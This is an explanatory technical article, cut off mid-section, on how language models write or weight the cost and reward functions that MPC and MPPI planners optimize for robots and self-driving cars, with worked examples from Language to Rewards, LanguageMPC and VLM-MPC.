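# Language-model-written reward and cost functions as commands to optimizing robot controllers

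## How a cost function makes a robot move

A robot moves because a computer sends its motors new commands, often hundreds of times a second. One way to choose those commands is to write a formula that scores how well the robot is doing and have a search algorithm, the optimizer, look for commands that score well. Engineers call the formula a cost function when low scores are good and a reward function when high scores are good, and reversing the sign turns one into the other. Writing these formulas by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. Researchers now also use large language models, which are trained on text and can write code, to produce the formulas from a person's typed request. The optimizer then searches for commands that score well under the formula, and the robot carries them out.

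*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for having a language model write a reward function instead of motor commands. People ask for an outcome, such as a robot standing up, and hardly ever for a torque of 15 newton-metres at the hip. Text written by people therefore contains plenty about outcomes and little about the low-level commands of any particular machine. A reward function can connect outcomes to commands because its terms have names and meanings that a language model can work with, and an optimizer can compute with it.

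What the optimizer does with the formula is ordinary control engineering, most of it older than language models.

### States, actions and costs

The state $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant, such as joint angles, speeds and the position of a cup on the table. The action $u$ is the list of numbers the controller sends out, for example motor torques or a target velocity for the gripper. A dynamics model $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. It can be a set of equations, a physics simulator or a neural network trained on recorded motion.

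Applying a candidate sequence of actions to the model, step after step, produces one simulated future, a rollout. The running cost $c(x, u)$ scores a single step of it, and the sum over all steps scores the whole. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, write this sum as

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} c(x_t, u_t)$$

where $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps that the prediction covers. Some controllers add a terminal cost, an extra charge on the last state that stands in for whatever comes after. With a reward in place of a cost, the optimizer maximizes the same kind of sum. The present state is fixed and the model determines all later ones, so $J$ depends on nothing except the sequence of actions, and the whole problem comes down to finding a sequence with a low $J$.

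A small cost for an arm that reaches toward a target might have three terms:

$$c = w_d \,\|p - p_{\text{target}}\|^2 + w_u \,\|u\|^2 + w_c \,[\text{collision}]$$

The first term penalizes the distance between the gripper's position $p$ and the target, the second penalizes effort, and the third adds a fixed amount in every step in which the arm touches something it should not (the bracket is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise). The weights $w_d$, $w_u$ and $w_c$ set how much each term counts relative to the others.

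Suppose a vase stands between the arm and the target, and the optimizer has two rollouts to choose from. On the straight path, the squared distances add up to 2 and the squared efforts to 4, and the arm touches the vase in one step. On the detour, the squared distances add up to 3 and the squared efforts to 6, with no contact. With $w_d = 1$ and $w_u = 0.1$, the straight path costs 2.4 before the collision term and the detour costs 3.6, so the optimizer chooses the detour only if $w_c$ is greater than 1.2. At $w_c = 0.5$, the straight path costs 2.9 in total, and the arm goes through the vase because the formula gives that path the lower cost.

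A hard constraint would rule out every motion that touches the vase, however low its cost was otherwise. A soft penalty, like the collision term here, keeps those motions in the search and only raises their cost.

Designers sometimes deliberately choose soft penalties over constraints because they work better. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) has a language model propose where a robot should touch an object, then adds a cost term that pulls the robot toward that point without requiring it to touch there. If the point is a little off, the planner can still find a better one nearby. Where a limit must hold regardless of the cost, some systems put a separate safety filter between the planner and the motors.

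Costs used in practice look much like the toy example, with more terms and odder weights. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, Howell and colleagues use six terms, each built on a quantity that is small when the task is solved. The height of the head above the feet, measured against a target, has a weight of 100, and so does keeping the centre of mass over the feet. Sideways speed of the centre of mass has a weight of 10, control effort 0.025 and joint speed 0.01. The 10,000-fold difference between the weights on head height and joint speed doesn't measure their relative importance, because the two terms have different units and one passes through a smoothed absolute value while the other is squared. Whoever sets a weight, engineer or language model, therefore needs some idea of how large its term will be when the robot is moving.

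### Planning while the robot moves

An optimizer could work out one long sequence of actions and let the robot play it back, but small errors would pile up, and any push from outside would spoil the rest. Model predictive control, MPC for short, plans again all the time instead. Howell and colleagues trace the idea to the late 1960s and its first publication to 1978; chemical plants used it, then vehicles and humanoid robots. One cycle goes like this:

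1. Sensors, and software that interprets them, supply the current state.
2. The planner takes the plan left over from the previous cycle, moved forward by one step, as its starting guess. This is the warm start.
3. It runs changed versions of that plan through the dynamics model, adds up the cost of each rollout, and improves the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the improved plan and nothing more.
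5. The next cycle begins from the newly measured state.

In practice, steps 3 and 4 often run side by side: one process sends out actions from the latest plan while another keeps improving it. In MuJoCo MPC, the open-source planning software that Howell and colleagues built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, each plan update took between 1 and 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They found that it rarely helps to perfect a plan within a cycle, because by then the robot has moved and the problem has changed.

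Constant replanning helps these controllers recover from disturbances. When a strong push knocked the simulated humanoid to the floor, it stood up again, although nobody had written a recovery routine. The cost function assigns a high cost to lying down, so the planner found a way to get up. The horizon limits this ability because the sum leaves out everything after step $T$.

Replanning does not make up for a wrong dynamics model, however. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers*, balanced a simulated pendulum with a standard planner, then added a slowly varying torque that the model did not include. With the same cost function, the planner succeeded in all 20 runs without the extra torque and in none with it. Once the controller estimated the disturbance from its own prediction errors and included it in the rollouts,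 all 20 runs succeeded. So a robot may misbehave under a language model's cost because the dynamics model is wrong, even when the cost is good, and the resulting behavior can look the same as that caused by a bad cost.

### Three optimizers

Planners differ in how they improve the plan (step 3), which affects what kind of cost they can use. The planners used repeatedly in work with language models are iLQG, predictive sampling and MPPI.

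The iterative linear quadratic Gaussian method (iLQG) uses derivatives to improve a plan. It simulates the current plan and computes how small changes in each state and action would change the next state and the cost. Working backwards from the end of the horizon, it then derives a better action for every step, along with a feedback rule that corrects the action if the robot strays from the predicted path. It tries several step sizes in parallel and keeps the best result. This is efficient, but it needs a cost with useful derivatives. The collision term in the example is 0 on one side of the vase's surface and 1 on the other, so its derivative is zero on both sides and doesn't indicate which way to steer. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) notes that planners of this kind may not apply to a cost or model without derivatives unless somebody smooths it first.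 A smoothed collision term would rise gradually as the arm nears the vase.

Predictive sampling needs no derivatives. It makes several copies of the current plan, adds random noise to each, rolls them out together with the unchanged plan, and keeps whichever has the lowest cost. Howell and colleagues used 10 rollouts per update, with horizons of 23 to 35 steps, for a standing humanoid, a four-legged robot on rough ground, and a robot hand turning a cube. Ten is very few, since plain random search needs exponentially more samples as the number of action variables grows, as Honda points out. Predictive sampling remains workable partly because of its warm start: the samples only have to improve on a plan that was good a few milliseconds earlier. The planner also compresses the plan by varying a few points on a curve and filling in the actions between them, so for the humanoid it searches over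 a few dozen numbers instead of several hundred.

Predictive sampling throws away everything it learned from the rollouts that lost. Model predictive path integral control, MPPI, uses them all. It too samples noisy versions of the current plan and rolls them out, but it then moves the plan to a weighted average of the samples, with more weight on the cheaper ones. An early description is *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015). Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, gave the method its standard form and drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track with it for more than 100 kilometres. If $S_k$ is the total cost of rollout $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ the noise added to the plan $U$ in that rollout, then, leaving out an extra charge for control effort that they add to $S_k$,

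$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}(S_k - \rho)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}(S_j - \rho)\right)}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = U + \sum_k w_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\rho$ is the lowest cost among the samples. Subtracting it doesn't change the weights, but it keeps the computer from rounding all the exponentials to zero. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost rollouts.

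A case with three rollouts can be done by hand. Say that the current plan begins by moving the gripper at 0.50 metres per second. The three samples change this first action by +0.20, −0.10 and −0.40, so they try 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, and their total costs come out at 1, 2 and 4. The temperature is 1. Subtracting the lowest cost leaves 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials of 0, −1 and −3 are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which add up to 1.418, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (more exactly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035). The change to the first action is then

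$$0.705 \times 0.20 \;-\; 0.259 \times 0.10 \;-\; 0.035 \times 0.40 \;\approx\; 0.10$$

and the robot moves at about 0.60 metres per second. Each rollout keeps its one weight for all the later actions in the plan, so the same sum, repeated for every step of the horizon, gives the whole new plan.

Predictive sampling, given the same three samples, would have picked 0.70. MPPI approaches that answer as the temperature goes to zero and all the weight lands on the cheapest rollout. At a very high temperature it approaches the plain average, 0.40, and the costs stop mattering. (The literature is confusing here. Howell and colleagues describe predictive sampling as MPPI with infinite temperature, while Williams and colleagues call $\lambda$ the inverse temperature. In the formula above, keeping only the best sample is the limit of small $\lambda$.)

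The rollout weights depend only on the differences between costs divided by the temperature $\lambda$, so the scale of a cost function written by a language model affects how the robot moves. If the model makes every weight in the cost function ten times larger, the three rollouts cost 10, 20 and 40. The order and ratios of the costs stay the same, as does the lowest-cost motion. But at temperature 1, almost all the weight now falls on the first rollout, and the robot moves at 0.70 instead of 0.60. Honda describes a small temperature as more aggressive and possibly less robust to disturbances, and says that in many systems people tune a fixed value by hand. A temperature tuned for one cost function can be wrong for the next unless the software rescales the costs first.

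Averaging can fail when an obstacle is straight ahead. Some good rollouts pass on the left and others on the right, so their average can run into the obstacle. According to Honda, the main remedy is to change how the planner fits a distribution to its samples, either by replacing MPPI's single bell curve with a different family of probability distributions or by using a different measure of how well the distribution fits.

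Graphics processors greatly speed up sampling planners because each rollout is independent of the others. Williams and colleagues sampled 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, which required about 4.8 million evaluations of the car's dynamics every second. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, MPPI with 500 rollouts of 30 steps finished its plan within about 7.4 milliseconds in 95 percent of cycles on a laptop's graphics processor. Large numbers of rollouts are not always necessary. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025), a paper on legged robots, describes one earlier planner that simulates 10,000 short rollouts in under 20 milliseconds and another that plans 100 times a second with only 30 to 50 rollouts.

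The question of which method works best is less settled than it seemed a few years ago. Howell and colleagues presented predictive sampling as a teaching example and a baseline, and were surprised by how well it compared with iLQG. Yu and colleagues concluded from that work that iLQG generally gives smoother and more accurate motion while sampling handles abrupt changes of contact better, so they used iLQG for a walking robot and predictive sampling for a robot hand. In *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control* (2025), iLQG with a faster way of computing derivatives outperformed all four sampling planners then in MuJoCo MPC on several contact-heavy tasks, including walking and balancing, and the sampling planners failed some of these tasks outright. The comparison did not include MPPI, and it used costs with smooth terms, which suit iLQG but which a language model may well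 not produce when it writes a cost freely.

### Training a policy beforehand

Reinforcement learning uses the same function during training, before the robot is put to work. A training run puts the robot, usually in simulation, through a very large number of attempts, adds up the reward from each attempt, and adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. The resulting network, called a policy, maps observations directly to actions. It runs quickly because the robot doesn't have to search or compute the reward while it works. Changing the reward requires another training run, however, whereas an MPC planner can use a new cost in its next cycle. The sum also usually differs a little, often continuing indefinitely with later rewards discounted instead of stopping at a short horizon. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*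 (Lee, 2026) presents the two approaches as complementary and based on shared mathematics. Designers also combine them. In *RGB* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, a policy trained by reinforcement learning guides the samples that MPPI then rolls out and averages.

### Where the language model comes in

In all of these procedures, the language model takes over one narrow job that an engineer used to do. In MPC, it supplies the function $c$, or only the weights in it, and the planner uses $c$ to score its rollouts in step 3 of the cycle. Conventional software still handles state estimation, the dynamics model, the search and the motor commands. The role of $c$ within step 3 depends on the planner. In predictive sampling, it determines which rollout counts as the best. In MPPI, it produces the costs $S_k$ and through them the averaging weights, and in iLQG it also determines the slopes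 that the method follows. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes the reward before training begins, and the training run uses it to score every attempt.

Howell and colleagues sketched this arrangement in 2022, without mentioning language models. They suggested placing a slower, higher-level agent above the planner, whose "actions" would set the planner's cost function. Their software already had sliders that let a researcher change the weights while the simulated robot moved and watch its behaviour change. A language model that adjusts the weights does the same job as a researcher using those sliders.

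The arrangement also suits language models, which are slow. In CoRAL, the joint controller runs 1,000 times a second, the MPPI planner 10 times a second, and the language model about once a second, asynchronously. The planner keeps minimizing the old cost, even if it is a poor one, until a revised cost arrives, so the robot does not have to stop and wait.

Honda notes that MPPI and related sampling planners require no particular structure in the cost function, whereas classical MPC often relies on a carefully designed terminal cost and terminal constraints to guarantee stability. This is convenient for a language model that writes free-form code, because any program that returns a number for each rollout will run. However, the method itself does not guarantee stability, and it does not reject a badly chosen formula. In the vase example, the planner would report no error with $w_c$ set to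 0.5.

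## Reward templates filled in by a language model

Language to Rewards (Yu et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) established this way of commanding a robot. Engineers wrote a reward template for each robot, which is a fixed set of reward terms for a language model to fill in. When a person typed an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the terms that applied and set their target values, and MuJoCo MPC planned the motion.

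### Language and costs before 2023

Researchers had been connecting sentences to costs for some years. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robot manipulation, describes a 2019 planner by Park and others that used a statistical language model, much simpler than today's, to turn an instruction into constraints on the robot's motion.

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a neural network that took an overhead image of a table, the position of the robot's gripper and a correction such as "go to the left of the bottle". It produced a map with a cost for every point on the table, and a similar map for speed. The software added the new cost to the one the planner was already minimizing. Constraints, such as staying away from an object, remained in the sum permanently, while an intermediate goal replaced the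 original goal until the robot reached it.

In simulation, the planner alone got stuck in 6.4 percent of cases, because it minimized the straight-line distance to the target and could end up behind an object. One correction from a person rescued 81 percent of those cases, and a second raised that to 93 percent. When the planner had no coordinates and only the sentence specified the goal, success fell to 65 percent and depended heavily on the wording. Among the cases that the planner could solve with coordinates, the robot succeeded in 95 percent with "stay away" instructions but in only 20 percent with "behind". Sharma and colleagues had trained the network on scenes with four household products, and on a real arm it handled references to new objects in 4 of 10 trials.

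Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as the reward function instead of a specially trained network. After each attempt by a learning agent, their software described the outcome in words and asked GPT-3 whether it matched what the user wanted. The software converted the yes-or-no answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The survey *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) calls this the first use of a large language model to design rewards for reinforcement learning.

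The agents in that study played games and negotiated, and none of them was a robot. In the negotiation task, the user gave GPT-3 three example conversations showing a style, such as stubborn or versatile. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers matched the intended style 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for agents whose reward came from a conventional model trained on the same examples and 84 percent for agents trained with the true reward.

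Yu and colleagues objected to both methods because of the resources they require. A trained network like that of Sharma and colleagues needs a lot of labelled language data, and scoring every rollout with a language model takes a great many queries during training. In Language to Rewards, the language model produces the parameters of a reward function and a planner finds actions that optimize it, so the language model doesn't have to process any rollouts.

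### The formula

Every reward in the system has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state and $a$ the action (the $x$ and $u$ of the earlier formulas). The residual $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from where it should be, and it is zero when the quantity is exactly right. The parameter $\psi_i$ usually holds the target value. The function $n_i$, a norm, turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest at zero, and $w_i$ is the weight. Because of the minus sign, the highest possible reward is 0, and every deviation from a target lowers it.

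The standard example is body height. Let $h$ be the height of the robot's torso and $\psi$ the height it should reach, so that the residual is $r = h - \psi$. With a squared norm, which the appendix specifies for all terms, the reward from this term is

$$R_h = -w\,(h - \psi)^2$$

A four-legged robot about the size of a dog has its torso about 0.3 metres above the ground when it stands normally, and about 0.65 metres when it stands upright on its hind legs. If the target height is 0.65 metres and the weight is 1.0, the reward for the normal stance is $-(0.3 - 0.65)^2 = -0.1225$. The reward rises to −0.0225 at 0.5 metres and to 0 at 0.65 metres, then falls again above the target.

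Yu and colleagues require norms that can be differentiated twice, which suits the iLQG planner, and a squared error meets that requirement.

The template for the four-legged robot has 20 terms, eight for the torso and three for each foot. The template for a robot hand has five: the distance between two objects (the palm counts as an object), an object's horizontal position, its height, its orientation, and how far a joint such as a drawer or a tap is open. Combining these simple terms can produce varied behavior. For example, a term for moving the palm close to a bowl and a term for turning the bowl 180 degrees together describe flipping the bowl.

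According to the paper's main text, the language model sets both the targets and the weights. But the appendix shows that the engineers chose the weights in advance, and the language model can only set a weight to zero, which switches off that term. So it cannot, for example, make height matter twice as much as pitch.

### From an instruction to a motion

GPT-4 handles an instruction such as "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human" in two stages, each with its own prompt.

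In the first stage, the Motion Descriptor, GPT-4 fills in a template of sentences about the robot, which has blanks for numbers and a few multiple-choice slots. For example, the sentences specify how many degrees the torso should pitch upward and how many metres high it should be. Lines about individual feet are optional. The prompt also contains facts that a language model is unlikely to guess, including the two torso heights above, and rules such as using as few lines as possible and assuming that the robot can do anything. In a blog post about the system, Yu and colleagues add that people can read and correct a description in words more easily than a reward function in code.

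In the second stage, the Reward Coder, GPT-4 receives the completed form and turns it into a short program. This prompt documents the functions that the program may call, gives one sample answer to show the layout, and forbids inventing new functions. One of the programs that came back for the standing task treats the left front foot like this:

```python
set_feet_pos_parameters("front_left", 0.65, None, None)
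```

The number is the height in metres to which the foot should rise. The value `None` switches a term off, in this case the foot's forward and inward positions. Similar lines treat the other three feet, a separate function sets the targets for the torso, and a final call starts the motion, by default for two seconds. Put back into the template, the program gives this reward:

| Term | Preset weight | Target for standing upright |
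|---|---|---|
| Torso position on the floor | 0.3 | the point (0, 0) |
| Torso height | 1.0 | 0.65 m |
| Heading | 0.3 | 0 (east) |
| Pitch | 0.6 | 90° |
| Roll | 0.1 | 0° |
| Forward, sideways and turning speed | 0.1 each | off |
| Height of the front feet | 2 each | 0.65 m |
| Height of the back feet | 2 each | 0 m |
| Feet forward and inward | 1 each | off |

The torso function requires either a heading or a turning speed, and either a location or a velocity, so the language model had to fill in values for them. It told the robot to face east and stay at the point (0, 0), which nobody had asked for. These extra targets do little harm here, but the planner still optimizes for them.

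The preset weights, which Yu and colleagues chose to give the terms about the same magnitude, don't balance them perfectly either. When the robot starts on all fours, the height term costs 0.1225, as before. The pitch is 90 degrees off, or 1.571 radians, so it costs $0.6 \times 1.571^2 \approx 1.48$, about twelve times as much. At the start of this task, the planner can reduce the cost far more by tipping the body up than by raising it.

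MuJoCo MPC then plans the robot's motion, as it would with a reward written by hand. The program contains no joint angles, torques or balancing routine. The planner keeps the robot up because a fall would leave the torso too low and at the wrong pitch.

Some instructions draw more on GPT-4's general knowledge. In an example on the project's website, Yu and colleagues tell the robot that it is late in the afternoon and ask it to head towards the sunset. Although they don't mention west or a gait, GPT-4's program sets the heading to west and makes the robot trot, with diagonal pairs of feet moving together. It also sets the forward speed to 0.5 metres per second and has the feet step twice a second.

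### Tests in simulation

Yu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated robots. The first was a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and its nine tasks included facing the sunrise, sitting down, rolling over, spinning with two paws lifted and standing on two feet. The final version of the paper still counts nine tasks, but its table lists twelve, including three added gaits. The second robot was an arm with a five-fingered hand, with 27 joints in total. Its eight tasks were touching, moving, lifting, flipping and uprighting objects, lifting two objects at once, turning on a tap and opening a drawer. Four of the eight had a numerical criterion for success. Lifting, for instance, required keeping the object above 0.4 metres for one second. The other four required a result described in words, such as a fully open drawer.

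GPT-4 wrote 10 responses for each task, and the planner ran 50 times on each response, for 500 runs per task. If all 50 runs of a response fail, the reward is probably wrong, while a mix of successes and failures means the reward can work but the planner has trouble optimizing it. For most tasks, the planner succeeded almost every time once the reward was right. Standing on two feet and setting a banana upright were harder, and results varied between runs of the same reward.

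The main comparison was with Code-as-Policies, in which the language model writes a program that calls ready-made movement skills, known as primitives. Language to Rewards solved 90 percent of the 17 tasks and Code-as-Policies solved 50 percent. Neither figure is a whole number of tasks, so they must be rounded or averaged. Yu and colleagues report a notably higher success rate for Language to Rewards on 11 tasks and a comparable one on the other six.

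The size of that gap depends on the primitives. For the hand, the baseline could move the palm to a position, open the hand and close it, and had to combine these motions for everything else. It did well on touching an object, which a primitive covers directly, and on sitting down, for which its prompt contained a nearly identical example. It failed when a task needed a movement outside its library of primitives. A larger library would probably have raised its score, but Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid the work of writing one.

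The pass rate, a measure borrowed from research on code generation, summarizes each method in one curve. The pass rate at $N$ is the share of tasks solved by the best of $N$ programs that the language model writes for each task. At $N = 1$, it measures how dependable a single response is. As $N$ grows, it approaches the share of tasks that the system can solve given enough attempts. A flat curve means that the first response is usually as good as the best of many.

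The headline figure can be much higher than the success rate a user would see. If each response had only a 30 percent chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of ten would solve it would be $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97 percent. A user who types an instruction once gets the 30 percent chance, unless the system can try several rewards in simulation first and tell which one worked. Yu and colleagues had success criteria for their 17 tasks, but a new request from a user comes without one.

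### What the intermediate description adds

Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the Motion Descriptor, so GPT-4 wrote reward code directly from the instruction. This version succeeded at some tasks but failed at others that needed more reasoning. When asked to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out any term that would bring the hand to the handle.

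A person asked to move a drawer knows to reach for the handle first, but the planner uses only the reward terms it is given. If the hand starts far from the drawer, none of the sampled plans moves the drawer within the horizon, so they all get the same score from the drawer term, and plans that bring the hand closer are not favored. Adding a term for the distance between palm and handle makes the scores differ from the first step.

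The same omission appears in the sample programs for the tap. Without the description, the code has only a term for the tap being open, but with it the code also has a term for the distance from the palm to the tap's handle.

Some of the credit for the improvement belongs to the engineers who wrote the form. The form for the hand begins with a required line for moving the palm close to an object, and GPT-4 chooses only which object. The engineers had therefore already written the step that the shorter version left out. The experiment shows that the form helps, but it can't separate the benefit of reasoning in words first from the benefit of the engineers' knowledge about how a hand opens things.

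Another test points the same way. Yu and colleagues removed nearly all the rules from one prompt, then from the other, then from both, leaving just the rule on output format. The full prompts worked best. Stripping the prompt of the coding stage did more damage than stripping that of the description stage. (In this passage the paper calls the two stages by the names of larger parts of the system, but the rules it lists identify them.)

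### Correcting the motion in conversation

MuJoCo MPC shows the motion as it plans, so a person can watch and type corrections. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this by teaching the simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk with four instructions.

The user first asked the robot to stand upright like a human, and GPT-4 produced the reward in the table above. The user then said that the front paws didn't need to be at any particular height, so GPT-4 removed the two front-foot terms, which let the planner use the front legs for balance.

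Next the user asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4 replaced the fixed location with a velocity of −0.2 metres per second (backward) and made the hind feet alternate, half a cycle apart. But it also set the feet to swing backward by 0.2 metres, so the robot would walk backward in the ordinary way. In a moonwalk the feet appear to step forward while the body slides back. The user explained this in the fourth instruction and asked for 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 changed the velocity to −0.5 and the swing from −0.2 to +0.2.

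GPT-4 had evidently not defined a moonwalk correctly in the reward, and one sentence from the user was enough to correct it. The correction changed the sign of one parameter, which was easy because the engineers had included a parameter for the direction in which the feet swing.

According to the notes accompanying *language to reward 2023*, Google DeepMind's released code for the project, the team recorded the moonwalk with an older simulation model whose motors were unrealistically strong. The robot can't moonwalk in the released model.

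In another demonstration, the user had the hand store an apple in a drawer, again in four instructions: open the drawer, put the apple inside while keeping the drawer open, let go and move the hand away, and close the drawer. GPT-4 wrote a new reward for each instruction. The second reward had to include a term for the open drawer again, since nothing else in it would have kept the drawer open. The user divided the task into stages and decided when each one was finished, neither of which the reward template can do.

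### On a real arm

Yu and colleagues then moved the system to a physical robot, an arm with a gripper on a mobile base. The planner needs the objects' positions, so they used a vision model that finds objects by name, combined its output with depth measurements, and placed a box of the right size and position in the simulation. A printed marker gave the position of the table. The planner planned the motion in this simulated scene, and the real arm followed it.

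In their June 2023 preprint, Yu and colleagues showed videos of a real arm pushing and grasping objects but reported no success rates. The final version added drawer opening and counted successes over 10 attempts at each of three tasks. The arm picked up an apple and a Rubik's cube 7 times each and opened the middle drawer 8 times. With only 10 attempts, 7 successes give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent for the true success rate. Yu and colleagues did not run the primitive-skill baseline on the real arm, so the comparison between the two methods comes only from simulation.

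The reward needed an addition before any of this worked. In simulation, the planner sometimes found fast, dexterous maneuvers that real hardware couldn't perform. Nothing in the reward counted against them, because the terms described where the apple should be and not how the arm should get it there. The engineers therefore wrote an extra term for steady movement, with five parts:

- a penalty on the gripper's speed once it exceeds 0.3
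- a penalty on joint speeds above 0.7
- a small penalty on the speed of the object
- a penalty on any difference in speed between gripper and object when they are within 0.1 of each other, which discourages tossing or rolling the object in the grip
- a penalty that favours an open gripper away from the object and a closed one near it

The last part goes beyond steadiness and gives a simple recipe for grasping. Yu and colleagues say it improved transfer to the real robot by encouraging a cleaner grasp. In the generated code, the whole addition is one call without arguments, next to the terms for bringing the gripper to the apple and raising the apple to 0.5 metres. GPT-4 doesn't set the addition's strength. The addition is still a soft penalty, so it doesn't rule out fast motions.

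### Limits of the template

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write the template and the reward terms by hand for every type of robot body. A template for a four-legged robot is no use for an arm. They also note that some motions, such as walking gracefully, are hard to describe in words, and suggest that a user might show the system a video instead.

A larger limit is that the language model can only request what the engineers have provided a term for. The hand's template, for example, has no term for contact force, and the method did poorly on contact-rich tasks in tests published in 2026. The design also has no rewards that change over time. A foot can follow a repeating pattern, because its target can be a wave with a set frequency and timing, but the reward can't specify that the robot should crouch and then jump. Supporting that would have meant redesigning the prompts.

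Yu and colleagues accepted the restrictions of a template for the sake of stability. In their blog post, they say that ideally the language model would write the whole reward function, as a formula of the robot's state and the time. In 2023 they found that language models still had trouble getting such a function right. Fixing the mistakes would also have required a user who could read the code, whereas anyone who had seen a moonwalk could correct the robot's attempt at one.

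## Language models that set the cost weights of driving planners

In Language to Rewards, engineers fixed the weights and GPT-4 chose the targets. In driving research, the language model sets much more of the weighting. An automated car's planner already has a cost function with terms for staying in the lane, keeping up speed, riding smoothly and avoiding other vehicles, and the language model changes their relative weights. This is the narrowest way to command a robot through its cost, because the model can't add a term or describe a new kind of motion. Changing the weights can still determine whether a car waits behind a slow truck or overtakes it.

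Engineers usually tune a planner's cost weights before the car goes on the road and then keep them fixed, so the same weights have to work for both an empty motorway and a crowded junction. Passengers also want different things, and few could express their preferences as weights. A language model could translate "I'm in a hurry" into weights.

### LanguageMPC and VLM-MPC

*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) placed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 above an MPC planner that drove a simulated car. The planner's cost is a weighted sum of penalized errors, like the reward in *Language to Rewards*. Its terms cover following a reference path, control effort and smoothness, and distance to other vehicles.

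Software describes the traffic to GPT-3.5 in words. GPT-3.5 first predicts which of three paths each vehicle will take and picks the vehicles that matter, and the planner ignores the rest. It then suggests an action by choosing from a list of acceleration and steering ranges. Finally, it picks cost weights from a prepared pool, including one that sets how strongly the planner follows the suggested action. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, for instance, GPT-3.5 suggests stopping and raises that weight, so that waiting has a lower cost than continuing along the path.

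Sha and colleagues tested the system on 25 difficult scenes for each of five situations, such as roundabouts and sudden obstacles. Across all 125 scenes, it had 3 collisions, compared with 13 for the same planner with fixed weights and 25 to 31 for each of four policies trained by reinforcement learning. It also drove more cautiously, taking 42 seconds on average to reach its goal at junctions without traffic lights, while the fixed-weight planner took 31. At roundabouts, its combined score for efficiency, time and safety was only 2 percent better than the fixed-weight planner's.

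It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the weights. When Sha and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, choosing the relevant vehicles lowered the combined cost at junctions without traffic lights from 235.6 to 218.5. Adding the suggested action and the adjusted weights lowered it further to 167.8, but the researchers added both at once, so most of that second drop may come from the suggested action.

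GPT-3.5 needed about 2.5 seconds per decision. In an emergency, a simple rule skipped the analysis of the other vehicles and cut the delay to under 1.5 seconds. All three collisions happened in the scenes with sudden obstacles, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that the model may respond too slowly to events that happen in less than a second.

*VLM-MPC* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to adjust a planner that only controls speed, keeping the car behind the vehicle ahead or stopping it at a line. The model receives the front camera image, a text description of the scene and typical values from earlier drives. It sets the planner's horizon, two weights (for control effort and for the gap to the vehicle ahead), the desired speed and the desired gap. The third weight, for keeping to the desired speed, stays fixed at 1. Fixing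 it removes little flexibility, because the optimal plan depends mainly on the ratios between the weights.

In one example, a car approaches a rainy intersection in Boston. The model first sets a desired speed of 6.5 metres per second. Five seconds later, when the car is closer, the model lowers this to 2.0, and the planner slows the car in time to stop. The change in target speed was critical here, and the weights mattered less.

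Long and colleagues ran the system on 303 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. They measured safety by the post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. When a language model planned the motion directly, this time fell below their one-second threshold in two of eight groups of scenes. The model also produced a trajectory with a deceleration of 23 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity.

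VLM-MPC kept the gap above one second in all eight groups, but so did the same planner with fixed average parameters, whose worst value (1.10 seconds) was slightly better than VLM-MPC's (1.03). VLM-MPC had the longer gap in six of the eight groups and slightly smoother motion in all eight. Long and colleagues also claim that it was safer than the recorded real drives, but their table shows longer gaps for the real drives in six of the eight groups. Most of the advantage over direct control thus seems to come from the planner, and a smaller part from the vision-language model.

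### A planner with six adjustable weights

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, let a language model set every ordinary weight in an MPPI planner. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the planner computed a new plan about ten times a second. The cost of one rollout is

$$S = w_{\text{lane}}\,C_{\text{lane}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,C_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{angle}}\,C_{\text{angle}} + C_{\text{control}} + C_{\text{risk}}$$

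The lane term penalizes sideways distance from a reference path, which may lead into another lane. The speed term penalizes the difference from a reference speed, and the angle term penalizes large steering angles. The control term has two weights of its own, for acceleration and for fast steering changes. The risk term is

$$C_{\text{risk}} = w_{\text{risk}}\,P + w_{\text{fixed}}\,[P > 0.05]$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability of a collision at a given step of the rollout. The second part applies only when $P$ exceeds 5 percent.

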